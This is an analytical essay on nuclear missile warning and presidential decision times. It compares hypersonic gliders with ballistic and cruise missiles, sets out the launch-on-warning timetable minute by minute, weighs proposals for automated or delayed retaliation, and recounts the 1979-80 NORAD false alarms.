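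At intercontinental ranges, the ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory arrived slightly before the hypersonic glider, and its lead grew with distance. The ballistic missile on a normal trajectory arrived last. From western Russia to the eastern United States, the glider takes 25 minutes and the normal ballistic missile roughly 30. The depressed-trajectory missile would be even faster with a realistic payload. A re-entry vehicle with one modern nuclear warhead can weigh 500 kg or less, and at that weight the missile covers 8,500 km in about 21 minutes.

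Whether gliders arrive sooner than ballistic missiles therefore depends on which ballistic path they are compared with. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* (2021), a plain-language version of the results, states that gliders take longer than comparable ballistic missiles. That is true of missiles on similarly flat paths, but a glider arrives five minutes sooner than a missile on the path assumed in the usual 30-minute figure.

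Tracy and Wright call this advantage modest, but a president with only ten minutes to decide would lose five of them. Still, submarines reduced the time available by much more decades ago.

In 2019 the commander of U.S. Strategic Command told senators that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes to arrive and that a hypersonic weapon could take half that or less, depending on its design and where it was launched. Tracy and Wright reply that a hypersonic weapon could arrive in 15 minutes only if it were launched much closer to the United States, which would shorten a ballistic missile's flight just as much. They think such comparisons helped the Pentagon win support for its own hypersonic programmes, and that people then repeated the halved flight time in public debate as a fact about the technology.

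Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Hypersonics Director Rebuts Critics, Step By Step* (2021) reports objections to the choice of glider: the HTV-2 was a decade-old experiment that never completed a full test flight and differs greatly from newer designs. Tracy and Wright accept that a better lift-to-drag ratio would improve performance, but it couldn't change the flight time much. Their glider begins its glide 10.1 minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, at 6.1 km a second. With a ratio of 2.6, the next 5,000 km take about 16 minutes by the shortcut above. Even a glider with no drag at all, which is physically impossible, would need just under 14 minutes, saving only two or three minutes on this route. A more powerful rocket would save more, but it would also let a ballistic warhead fly a quicker path.

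### What radar and satellites detect

Flight time is only the upper limit on warning, because the clock starts at detection. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a ground radar can't normally detect anything below its horizon. The distance at which an object comes into view is roughly:

*distance ≈ √(2Rh)*

where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and *h* is the object's altitude. A glider at 50 km comes into view about 800 km away. An object at 600 km comes into view at about 2,800 km.

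Richard Speier and three colleagues at RAND calculated in 2017 that, assuming a smooth Earth, a ground radar would detect a ballistic warhead with a 3,000-km range about 12 minutes before impact, but a glider only about six minutes before, because of this difference in altitude. The figures are widely quoted, including in the American Foreign Policy Council's *Hypersonic Weapons Primer* (2019).

Calculation supports these figures. A ballistic warhead with that range climbs to a little over 600 km. It rises above the horizon of a radar beside the target when it is about 2,300 km away, just under 12 minutes before impact. Gliders of similar range are slower than the HTV-2 and fly lower. *Hypersonic Weapons* (Wright and Tracy, 2023) gives typical altitudes of 38 km at Mach 10 and 28 km at Mach 5, which put the radar horizon at 600 to 700 km. At around Mach 6, a glider covers that distance in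 six minutes.

These calculations assume that the defender has only a radar near the target. Radars further forward would give earlier warning, and so would satellites, which are high enough that the horizon doesn't hide a low-flying glider from them as it does from a radar. American and Russian warning satellites detect the rocket's exhaust, and a long-range glider needs the same sort of rocket as an intercontinental ballistic missile. Russia's Avangard glider rides on a converted one. The launch is therefore as bright as that of a ballistic missile, and the satellite warning starts just as early.

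Tracy and Wright then asked whether satellites could also follow the glider after its rocket burns out. Air friction heats its surface to well over 1,000°C, so it glows strongly in the infrared. They compared that glow with the faintest signal that each generation of American satellite could reliably detect:

- For the older Defense Support Program satellites they used a threshold of 20 kilowatts per steradian, a measure of infrared brightness in a given direction. A glider that starts at 6 km a second stays brighter than this for the first 19 minutes of its glide, or about three quarters of its maximum glide distance.
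- For the newer Space-Based Infrared System they used 6 kilowatts per steradian in a wider band of wavelengths. The glider stays above that level for essentially the whole glide.

Pentagon officials had described gliders as at least 20 times dimmer than the targets American satellites normally track. Tracy and Wright agree that gliders are much dimmer than a rocket exhaust, but they argue that the relevant comparison is with the faintest signal a satellite can detect. The satellites' real sensitivity is secret, so their thresholds are estimates. The one for the newer satellites comes from a 2004 American Physical Society study of a hypothetical system with similar technology. The older satellites might also lose a glider for a time near the poles, where they view it from a poor angle. None of this affects detection of the launch, from which warning time is counted.

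Gliders may still leave the defender less time in a way that flight times don't show. American warning staff want radar to confirm what infrared satellites have detected, and infrared tracking of the glide can't replace that check. If radar detects a glider six minutes before impact instead of 12, the total warning time is the same, but the time left after radar confirmation is halved. A leader who waits for confirmation then has less time to decide, while acting without it raises the risk of responding to a false alarm.

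### Three different "six minutes"

The number six appears so often in this debate that writers have mixed up three separate quantities.

One six-minute figure covers the entire flight of a hypersonic cruise missile. In Defense One's *Concerns mount over spread of hypersonic technology* (2017), the RAND engineer Richard Moore says that such missiles, launched from aircraft, could reach targets in as little as six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin probably use this remark. The figure assumes a nearby launch. Russia's Tsirkon cruise missile reportedly flies at Mach 6 to 8, so it would cover roughly 650 to 850 km in six minutes. Russia would first have to bring a ship, submarine or aircraft that close to the target.

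Another is the radar warning time for a 3,000-km glider. Moore was one of Speier's co-authors on the RAND study, so the same engineer worked on both figures, which probably made them easier to confuse.

The third is the time a president has to decide. Leonard David, who writes about spaceflight, summarized the RAND study by saying decisions would in some cases "need to be made in six minutes". But assessment, transmission and launch would take some, perhaps all, of those six minutes. For a missile from Russia, which satellites detect at launch, analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have under ten minutes to decide.

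Space Symposium's *Strikes in Ukraine Spotlight U.S., European Deficits in Hypersonic Arms Race* goes further, describing the six minutes as about a quarter of the warning leaders would have of an intercontinental ballistic missile. This compares radar warning of a medium-range glider with satellite warning of a missile fired from another continent. The gap is much smaller under equal conditions. If both weapons fly 3,000 km and the defender has only radar, the warning is six minutes for the glider and 12 for the ballistic missile. If both fly from Russia to the United States and satellites detect the launch, it is about 25 minutes for the glider and 30 for the ballistic missile.

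### The Pentagon's reply

Michael White, then the Pentagon's director for hypersonic research, did not dispute the intercontinental flight times but told Breaking Defense that they were "not the relevant metric", because nobody was building gliders to arrive five or ten minutes sooner. In his view, gliders matter because they can manoeuvre.

Much of this argument is about missile defence. Interceptors need precise, continuous tracking, and gliders fly too low for the American interceptors that work in space. Both sides agree that gliders are hard to shoot down, but evading interceptors doesn't reduce the time available for ordering retaliation. As Tracy told Breaking Defense, a state that only needs to know a missile is coming can manage with the satellites it has.

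White's point about the target bears more directly on the decision, because a president may want to know whether the warheads are heading for the missile silos, where waiting means losing weapons, or for an air base on the coast. After a ballistic missile's rocket burns out, gravity is almost the only force on the warhead, so computers can predict where it will land. A glider can turn, so its target is harder to predict. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Space Sensors and Missile Defense* (2023) likewise notes that manoeuvring payloads make it hard to project the target and time of impact from the boost phase.

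Tracy and Wright answer that physics limits this uncertainty. By the time their glider became too dim for the newer satellites, it could travel only another 400 km forwards and 200 km sideways, so it would threaten an area about the size of Pennsylvania. Ground radar would then detect it. This is a good answer for the last minutes of the flight, but a president has to decide well before then. Ten minutes before impact, the glider in their 8,100-km example still has nearly 3,000 km to go, and its possible targets are far apart. White's argument is stronger on this point, and the loss of time is real, although nobody has quantified it.

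He also said that a glider might fly around the sector that a radar searches. That is possible, but a glider turns by rolling to one side and using part of its lift to change direction, so it sinks into denser air and slows down. A detour also makes the route longer. China reportedly tried a more extreme version in 2021. According to *Technology Acquisition and Arms Control* (2022), the tests involved sending a hypersonic missile into orbit and around the globe, and reports described it as able to evade American early warning. Such a weapon could approach from a direction that few radars cover, but it would take longer to arrive than an ordinary ballistic missile, because an object in low orbit needs about 45 minutes to go halfway round the Earth. The satellites would detect the launch, though staff might mistake it for a space launch.

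More satellites should reduce the uncertainty about a glider's target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Hypersonic Missiles' Greatest Strength Also Makes Them Vulnerable* describes a U.S. plan to have more than 90 warning and tracking satellites in low orbit and 27 in medium orbit before the end of the decade.

White's case is strongest at shorter ranges. All the American hypersonic programmes he described were for non-nuclear weapons with regional ranges, where the existing alternatives were bombers and cruise missiles slower than sound. A strike that takes bombers or cruise missiles two hours or more takes a hypersonic weapon 10 to 20 minutes. The War Zone's *Air Force Says New Hypersonic Missile Will Hit Targets 1,000 Miles Away* quotes an American general who said that one air-launched glider would cover almost 1,000 miles in 10 to 12 minutes. This greatly shortens the time to respond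 for a country that has faced only slow cruise missiles, but not for one already within range of ballistic missiles, which the Union of Concerned Scientists finds are faster even at regional ranges.

Countries without good warning satellites are the most exposed, because their warning begins only when a missile crosses the radar horizon. China was reportedly still developing a satellite system, with Russian help, when Tracy and Wright published their paper. RAND's *U.S.-Russia-China Cooperation Could Hinder the Proliferation of Hypersonic Missiles* (2017), which announced the Speier study, dealt mainly with the spread of these weapons beyond the three leading powers. Speier warned that this spread would give nations "an incentive to become trigger-happy". His warning makes more sense for a country that depends on radar than for the United States, the subject of Lowther and McGiffin's argument.

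### Quicker ways to shorten the warning

An attacker who wants to leave the other side less time has better options than a long-range glider, most of them old. The simplest is to fire from closer. The standard equations for a ballistic arc give flight times of about 15 minutes over 3,000 km, 12 minutes over 2,000 km and eight minutes over 1,000 km, and powered flight adds a little more. Submarines can fire from these distances with missiles that have existed for decades. A depressed trajectory cuts the time further and keeps the missile below the radar horizon for longer, but it reduces range or payload.

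Cruise missiles can give the shortest warning, even though they are the slowest. Lewis and Postol (1992), in *Long-range Nuclear Cruise Missiles and Stability*, judged that neither the United States nor the former Soviet states had air surveillance that could reliably detect them, so a small attack might go unnoticed until the weapons arrived. Cruise missiles are hard to detect because they fly low. According to the horizon formula, a missile 50 metres above the ground comes within a ground radar's line of sight only about 25 km away, and at 900 km an hour it covers that distance in 100 seconds. Cruise missiles also lack the large rocket whose exhaust reveals a ballistic missile or a glider. The Mitchell Institute (2022), an American air-power research group, makes a similar point about weapons that fly very low.

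| Missile | Distance | Flight time | Likely first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic, normal path | Russia to the United States | About 30 minutes | Satellites, at launch |
| Glider | Western Russia to the eastern United States | About 25 minutes | Satellites, at launch |
| Ballistic, depressed path, 500-kg payload | 8,500 km | About 21 minutes | Satellites, at launch |
| Ballistic, normal path, from a submarine or nearby base | 2,000 km | About 12 minutes | Satellites, at launch |
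| Ballistic, normal path, from a submarine or nearby base | 1,000 km | About 8 minutes | Satellites, at launch |
| Hypersonic cruise missile | 650 to 850 km | About 6 minutes | Possibly radar, late in the flight |
| Subsonic cruise missile | 2,000 km | Over 2 hours | Ground radar in the last two minutes, or nothing |

The cruise missile is the best evidence for Lowther and McGiffin's worry about time, but better sensors would help more than a faster decision. A radar on an aircraft 10 km up could in principle detect the same low-flying missile about 380 km, or 25 minutes, away, unless the missile was too stealthy. CSIS's *Getting on Track* argues for putting sensors on aircraft and satellites to track hypersonic missiles too. An enemy can attack these sensors and the links that carry their data.

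Countries can also base land-based missiles closer to their targets. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km ended in 2019. Russia fired a new missile of this class, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, and said in August 2025 that it would no longer observe its moratorium on deploying such missiles. The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon, a non-nuclear glider with a reported range of more than 2,775 km, would also have broken the treaty. An ordinary ballistic missile launched from 2,000 km away takes about 12 minutes to reach its target, and a glider would arrive little or no sooner.

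An ordinary ballistic missile covers the roughly 700 km between Islamabad and New Delhi in under seven minutes. India and Pakistan have faced flight times this short for as long as they have had missiles of that range, and hypersonic weapons would hardly change them.

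## The launch-on-warning timetable, minute by minute

Published estimates of how much time an American president would have to decide on a response to a Russian missile attack range from two minutes to ten. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis allows two or three minutes at best, out of a missile flight of about 30 minutes. In The Japan Times (2017), Bruce Blair gave a maximum of ten. Different assumptions about the steps before and after the decision can explain most of the gap. Former officers and declassified documents describe these steps in some detail.

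### Before the decision

American satellites detect the rockets almost at once. Warning crews in Colorado and Nebraska have three minutes from the first sensor reports to judge whether North America is under attack, according to Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. They get plenty of practice because they have to assess some missile test or space launch every day.

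If the crews think the attack may be real, officers start a conference call. The call normally goes through increasingly senior people before it reaches the president, but in a massive surprise attack the Pentagon command centre would probably bring him in immediately. A former official told Knight-Boyle that the centre contacts the White House Military Office, which finds the president and connects him to a secure line. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

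Radar evidence arrives later because the American warning radars have a range of about 3,000 miles. They would detect intercontinental missiles roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where the missiles came from.

The head of Strategic Command then briefs the president on the options. Blair writes that this briefing may last only 30 seconds in some high-threat situations, and the president must then decide within six minutes. In his memoirs, Ronald Reagan wondered how anyone could apply reason in six minutes to "a blip on a radar scope".

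### After the decision

The president has to decide early enough for the missiles to launch before the enemy's warheads arrive. Checking his identity code takes seconds. The Pentagon centre then takes one minute to send the order, according to Knight-Boyle, or a couple of minutes, according to Blair. The crews of the land-based Minuteman missiles can complete their checklist in a little over a minute. Blair estimates that as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order. Submarines take about 15 minutes.

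A missile that has just left its silo is still in danger from nearby explosions. In a 1975 report published by the National Security Archive, RAND researchers estimated that Minutemen would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. That fits Blair's figure if the climb takes about two minutes, so the timetables below use seven minutes.

Some analysts have assumed a much slower launch. A Cold War study by the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas allowed four minutes to decode messages and transmit the launch command, and another 11 for the crews to carry it out. The long interval was meant to stop any crew from firing before all the others were ready. Blair, who was a launch officer in the early 1970s, replied that the crews needed three minutes at most.

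### An attack by land-based missiles

| Minutes after the enemy's launch | Step | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Satellites detect the rockets | 1 |
| 1 to 4 | Warning crews make a first assessment | 3 |
| 4 to 10 | The president joins the conference, and everyone waits for radar | 6 |
| 10 to 12 | Staff check the radar tracks against the satellite data | 2 |
| 12 to 13 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president | 1 |
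| 13 to 23 | The president decides | 10 |
| 23 to 30 | Identity check, transmission, launch and climb | 7 |

The times for detection, the radar check and the briefing are assumptions. The rest follow from the accounts above. The sum is then:

*decision time = 30 − (13 + 7) = 10 minutes*

This matches Blair's maximum. If McDonnell Douglas's 15 minutes replace the last seven, the president has only two minutes. That is close to Lewis's estimate, although Lewis may have reached it differently.

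The president can start deliberating before radar evidence arrives. If he joined at minute six and heard a one-minute briefing, he would have 16 minutes until the deadline, with only satellite evidence for the first few. In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, the critics Montoya and Kemp put the interval anywhere between zero and 20 minutes. Small changes in the assumptions produce most of that range.

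### An attack from submarines

A submarine-launched missile could arrive in 12 to 15 minutes. Radar would probably not delay the decision. By the horizon formula, a missile fired 1,000 km from a coastal radar comes into view at an altitude of about 80 km, perhaps two minutes into its flight, if the radar covers that direction.

The human steps take longer than detection. Suppose that detection takes one minute, the first assessment three, connecting the president two, and the briefing half a minute, for a total of six and a half minutes. The time left to decide depends on the target. If the warheads are heading for the silos, the missiles there need seven minutes to get clear. If they are heading for Washington, the order only has to leave the capital before they arrive, which takes about two minutes.

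| Target | Minutes needed after the decision | Decision time, 15-minute flight | Decision time, 12-minute flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | 7 | 1½ minutes | None (1½ minutes too late) |
| Washington | 2 | 6½ minutes | 3½ minutes |

A president already on the line because of a crisis would gain two minutes in every case, while one who was asleep or travelling would probably lose more than two.

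In 1981 Pentagon analysts were more pessimistic. They allowed only three and a half minutes for assessment, decision and transmission, from the moment the first submarine-launched missile broke the surface to the first attacks on the command system. They concluded that no combination of systems and procedures was fast enough, even with American forces on high alert. This was part of the reason the Reagan administration spent heavily on the command system.

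Submarines could also shorten the timetable for a land-based attack. In 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, worried about a "pindown" attack, in which submarine missiles explode above the American silos to keep the missiles inside from launching. The attacker's land-based missiles, which take longer to arrive, could then destroy them on the ground. The planners thought firing on warning was the best military response but politically unacceptable.

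### What a machine could shorten

Physics limits how much some of the steps can be shortened. Software can't detect a rocket before it is launched, enable a radar to detect a warhead below its horizon, or make a Minuteman climb faster. Sending the order and completing the checklists already take only about three minutes, so automating them further might save one or two.

In a land-based attack, speeding up the first human assessment would save little time, because the radar evidence doesn't arrive until minute ten. Software that checked the radar tracks instantly would save two minutes. Together with a faster launch, it might give the president 13 or 14 minutes instead of ten.

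The gain matters more in a submarine attack. If software cut the first assessment from three minutes to a few seconds, a president facing a 15-minute attack on the silos would have over four minutes to decide instead of one and a half. But he would have very little time to question the software's assessment.

The Pentagon is working on tools of this kind. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, found that in the most urgent cases the president would probably get his information by voice or video call, without the visual aids he would have for a hurricane. The Air Force was leading work on a better display. Agahi notes that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit more recently announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that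 analysts might miss.

Starting the procedure earlier gains time without speeding up any step. Blair writes that Strategic Command now tries to begin the procedure before anyone has confirmed an attack, and sometimes before a missile has left the ground. This leads to more ambiguous alarms. Staff have notified presidents several times of a possible imminent threat, which Blair says did not happen even in the close calls of the Cold War.

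Only automated retaliation would remove the conference, the briefing and the decision. It could therefore launch the missiles in time during a 12-minute attack on the silos, which no advisory tool could make possible. A machine that recognised the attack at once would have about four minutes to spare. The timetable does support automation in this case, but only for missiles in silos.

### Minutes for evidence and minutes for thought

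The time before the deadline is split between collecting evidence that an attack is real and deciding how to respond. A machine that decided instantly could use all of that time to collect evidence.

In the land-based attack above, the president starts to decide at minute 13. A machine could collect radar tracks for ten more minutes, until minute 23. It might even wait for proof, since the United States has sensors that detect nuclear explosions. In a combined attack, the submarine warheads aimed at Washington would explode by minute 15, so a machine that launched only after an explosion on American soil could still save the silo missiles from the slower warheads. A faulty warning computer could not set it off. In 1970 a Pentagon advisory panel said it was possible that no president could be sure retaliation was justified without confirmation of such explosions.

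This is a better argument for automation than speed alone because it suggests that a machine could be more cautious than a human. An attacker could defeat the plan by timing all the warheads to arrive together, but its submarines would have to delay their launch, giving up much of the surprise against the command system.

However, a government worried enough about decapitation to automate its retaliation would be tempted to set the machine to fire early. Every minute the machine waits gives the attacker a chance to destroy the sensors and communication links it depends on.

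The two kinds of minutes are also harder to separate than the timetable suggests. Chambers and colleagues describe people going back and forth between the situation and the possible responses, because a better understanding of one changes the other. They reject the usual picture of a straight line from warning to options to order. An adviser who asks why Russia would attack when there is no crisis is deliberating, but the answer is also evidence about whether the attack is real. Judging a threat takes political and military context, which Agahi thinks software may lack. More minutes of radar data would not supply that context, nor would they show whether the incoming warheads are armed, which Montoya and Kemp say no sensor can detect.

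Removing the deliberation also removes the person who might doubt the evidence. A president can get part of automation's advantage without giving up the decision. He could decide at minute 15 to launch at minute 23 unless the radar evidence changed, and keep listening in the meantime.

### Which states keep the option

The United States put a launch-under-attack option into its nuclear war plan in October 1979. The option at first covered only Minuteman missiles, but planners added bombers and submarines in the 1980s. Ronald Reagan signed a directive stating that the country would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but that Soviet planners must remain very unsure how it would respond. George W. Bush criticised the high alert of American missiles while running for president, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but neither changed the posture.

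Accounts differ on how strongly the procedure pushes a president to launch. Blair wrote in 2018 that exercises still featured "jamming", or pressing the president for a quick order to retaliate. Chambers and colleagues, who interviewed 33 experts and officials a year later, found that the conference scripts had become more conversational and that training paid less attention to a massive surprise attack. Blair campaigned against the posture and the Pentagon commissioned the other study, so some of the difference may reflect who produced each account.

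Russia's position is less well documented. Soviet officials at first thought launch on warning was impossible because their warning systems were too poor. In the late 1970s American intelligence told President Jimmy Carter that up to 70 per cent of Soviet land-based missiles might be ready to fire in about three minutes. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy, but Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disagrees about the Soviet period. Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 strongly suggest that Russia has a launch-on-warning posture now.

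If so, its leaders have a tighter timetable than the Americans. Postol (2022) calculates that Russia would get only seven or eight minutes' warning of missiles from American submarines, a quarter to a third of what American leaders have, because its satellites don't watch the whole globe and it must rely on radar. Under the assumptions used above for the United States, assessment, conference, briefing and transmission take seven and a half minutes. That would leave Russia's leaders no time to decide or launch their missiles. They must work much faster than the Americans, accept the loss of their silo missiles, or arrange for retaliation that doesn't depend on those missiles.

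China is now acquiring the option to launch on warning, which the Pentagon's December 2025 annual report on China calls "early warning counterstrike". As Erickson (2025) summarises the report, China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably then track the missile from thousands of kilometres away, potentially early enough for China to fire before it lands. American crews take about as long to make their first assessment as China's satellites take to deliver an alert. If the rest of China's system worked as quickly as the American one, its leaders might therefore have about as much time to respond to a 30-minute attack as a US president would.

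According to Breaking Defense (2025), the Pentagon thinks China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuelled missiles, very likely to support early warning counterstrike. The same Pentagon report, cited by the Heritage Foundation, identifies two more probable warning satellites, launched in 2024 and early 2025. The Pentagon expects China to keep refining the capability and training with it for the rest of the decade, according to the Washington Times (2025).

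### Where the deadline comes from

Critics of launch on warning argue that states impose the deadline on themselves by keeping missiles in silos that an enemy can find and destroy. Chambers and colleagues want to keep the option, but they largely agree about where the pressure comes from. A submarine at sea is very hard to find, and bombers can take off on warning and return if it proves false. Only silo missiles can neither move nor be recalled, so they are the most likely source of time pressure for the United States. That pressure would be high only in a massive attack that looked likely to succeed, because a small one would leave hundreds of missiles intact.

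Britain does not face the same launch deadline as the United States, even though Russian missiles would reach it sooner. It keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and has no silo missiles to save, so its prime minister does not need to launch within minutes.

In 1970 Paul Nitze, a veteran American official who helped negotiate arms limits with the Soviet Union, listed three answers to the growing threat to American missile silos: acquire a first-strike capability, adopt launch on warning, or move the missiles to sea. He thought launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. A 1978 Pentagon study said that a president could decide whether to launch in a few minutes, but that policy should not require him to.

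Saving the silo missiles may also be less urgent than the timetable implies. William Odom, a military aide in Carter's White House, complained in 1979 that the launch-under-attack option was aimed at Soviet silos that would already be empty. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) cites MIT simulations in which hundreds of Minutemen survive a first strike. It also cites an analysis that found the United States would have more warheads per remaining target after a Russian attack than before it, because Russia would have emptied so many of its own silos.

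Chambers and colleagues name a second source of pressure besides the silos, the vulnerability of the president and the command system. A president who expected to be dead in ten minutes might feel that he had to give the order immediately, even if every American missile were on a submarine. Taking missiles out of silos would remove the deadline for saving them, but the fear of decapitation would remain. Blair also thought the command system acutely vulnerable.

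### Delaying the launch instead of the decision

The "decide under attack" proposal addresses both problems. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, set it out in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). Submarines, bombers and any surviving silo missiles would wait a few hours before carrying out the president's order. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, and it would stand if the attack was real and killed him.

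Winnefeld compares four outcomes:

- The attack is false and the president does not launch, so it is only a close call.
- The attack is real and he launches, as deterrence requires.
- The attack is real but he is too unsure to act. A delayed order gives him something he can do despite his doubts.
- The attack is false and he launches. Today nobody could call the missiles back, but with a delayed order he could stop them before they left.

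He would keep the option of immediate launch for a president who was certain. Falcone and colleagues would replace the launch-under-attack posture altogether, partly because machine learning in the warning system could make a false alarm look more convincing.

The delay may have a side effect. A president would probably give an order that he could cancel more readily than one that he couldn't. Suppose that a false alarm leads to an immediate launch order with probability *a*, or to a delayed order with probability *b*, and that the chance of failing to cancel the delayed order is *c*. The delayed order is safer only if:

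*b × c < a*

If presidents were ten times as likely to give a delayed order as an immediate one, cancellation would have to work more than nine times out of ten to reduce the risk of a mistaken launch. Winnefeld thinks it almost always would, because after a false alarm the president is alive and the communications are intact. Falcone and colleagues note an exception, in which an enemy convincingly fakes an attack across several warning systems and then cuts the communications. They think the delay and the other ways of sending a message would make this hard to do.

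Winnefeld insists that his plan is not automatic like Russia's "Dead Hand", since a person gives the order. Like a dead man's switch, however, it leads to a launch if the president is silent after giving that order. The plan starts only when he chooses, lasts a few hours and needs no computer to judge whether an attack is under way. For a state worried about decapitation, it provides much of what automated retaliation is meant to provide, with far less new machinery.

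### Giving up the prompt launch

Blair wanted to remove the deadline more completely. He proposed scrapping both the silo missiles and launch on warning, and relying mainly on submarines, which can wait months for orders. He would spend money first on protecting the command system, and in a crisis he would give priority to getting the president and possible successors to command posts that could survive. Former Defense Secretary William Perry and the arms-control advocate Tom Collina propose a milder change: taking the silo missiles off alert so that nobody could launch them within minutes.

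Supporters of the silos reply that the silos make a first strike very difficult. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* points to 400 missiles spread across 450 silos, with 45 launch centres and an aircraft that can also launch them. An enemy would need many warheads to destroy them all. That is a good argument for having silos, but it holds even if the missiles never launch on warning, because the enemy has to use those warheads either way.

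Taking the missiles off alert has practical problems. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that the Minuteman's guidance system was designed to stay on all the time and fairly often fails to restart after maintenance. He also fears that in a crisis the two sides would race to put missiles back on alert, and that whichever finished first might be tempted to strike. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) surveys this dispute, which has gone on since the end of the Cold War.

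Weaver proposes raising the readiness of the other forces. On an ordinary day, losing the silo missiles would greatly reduce the president's options. In a crisis, the United States could send more submarines to sea and put bombers on alert, so the silo missiles would matter much less. Knight-Boyle objects that an adversary might see these steps as preparation for an attack.

The main objection to giving up prompt launch is that it would weaken deterrence. Chambers and colleagues argue that Russia would be more likely to consider a disarming strike if it were confident of catching the missiles in their silos. They therefore reject abolishing the option, and recommend better-prepared advisers, more survivable forces and communications, and earlier warning. RAND researchers made a similar argument in a 1975 report. They wanted the United States to be technically able to launch under attack,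 so that no enemy would dare assume it couldn't, but they advised against declaring a policy of doing so.

By this argument, the option to launch on warning deters an attacker who can't be sure that the silos will still be full, whether or not a president would ever use it. Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials preferred to keep Moscow uncertain, and the Pentagon cancelled an Air Force plan to demonstrate the capability by firing a test missile in response to a satellite warning.

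## False alarms on record and what they imply for a machine

A launch on warning is only as safe as the warning itself, and warning systems regularly produce doubtful signals. In 1979 American command posts held 1,544 routine conference calls about sensor readings, and another 78 about readings that might have meant a threat to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 of the routine calls and 69 of the more serious ones. Two senators who investigated the system, Hart and Goldwater (1980), reported these counts in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Over the same 18 months, officers moved to the next level, a threat assessment conference with senior commanders, only four times. They had never held a missile attack conference, which would bring in the president.

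Real objects caused two of those four alarms. In October 1979 a radar detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit and registered it as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned William Odom, the White House military aide, at four in the morning, and he later said the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one appeared to be heading for the United States. The other two alarms began inside the warning system, and declassified documents describe them in detail.

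### A test scenario on the live screens

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's live warning displays showed a simulated Soviet attack of more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained the incident to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Test data had entered the live computer system, which automatically passed it on to other command centres.

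The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. The Pentagon and Strategic Air Command received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD's computers, so their officers noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong. Brown wrote that they judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's own assessment at eight minutes. In the meantime, ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president aboard. No nuclear forces went on alert.

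Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

The best-known story about the November 1979 alarm may describe the alarm of 3 June 1980 instead. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defence secretary. Gates writes that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. A third call reported a false alarm one minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president. Gates mentions exercise tapes, which points to November. But Geoffrey Forden, a specialist on warning systems, writes in PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the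 November alarm began shortly before nine in the morning. The June alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. and filled the screens with numbers made up largely of twos, which seems closer to the hour and the figure of 2,200 in Gates's account.

### A faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began randomly changing some of the zeros to twos.

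Brown described three incidents to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. On 3 June it showed two submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within two minutes the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false reading, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed. Officers held a threat assessment conference, which led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. The president's command aircraft taxied into position but stayed on the ground, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) passed on. The conference ended 32 minutes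 after the first false reading.

People had recognised the error much sooner. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data was wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and each post had different numbers. The senators say the last conference was held to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

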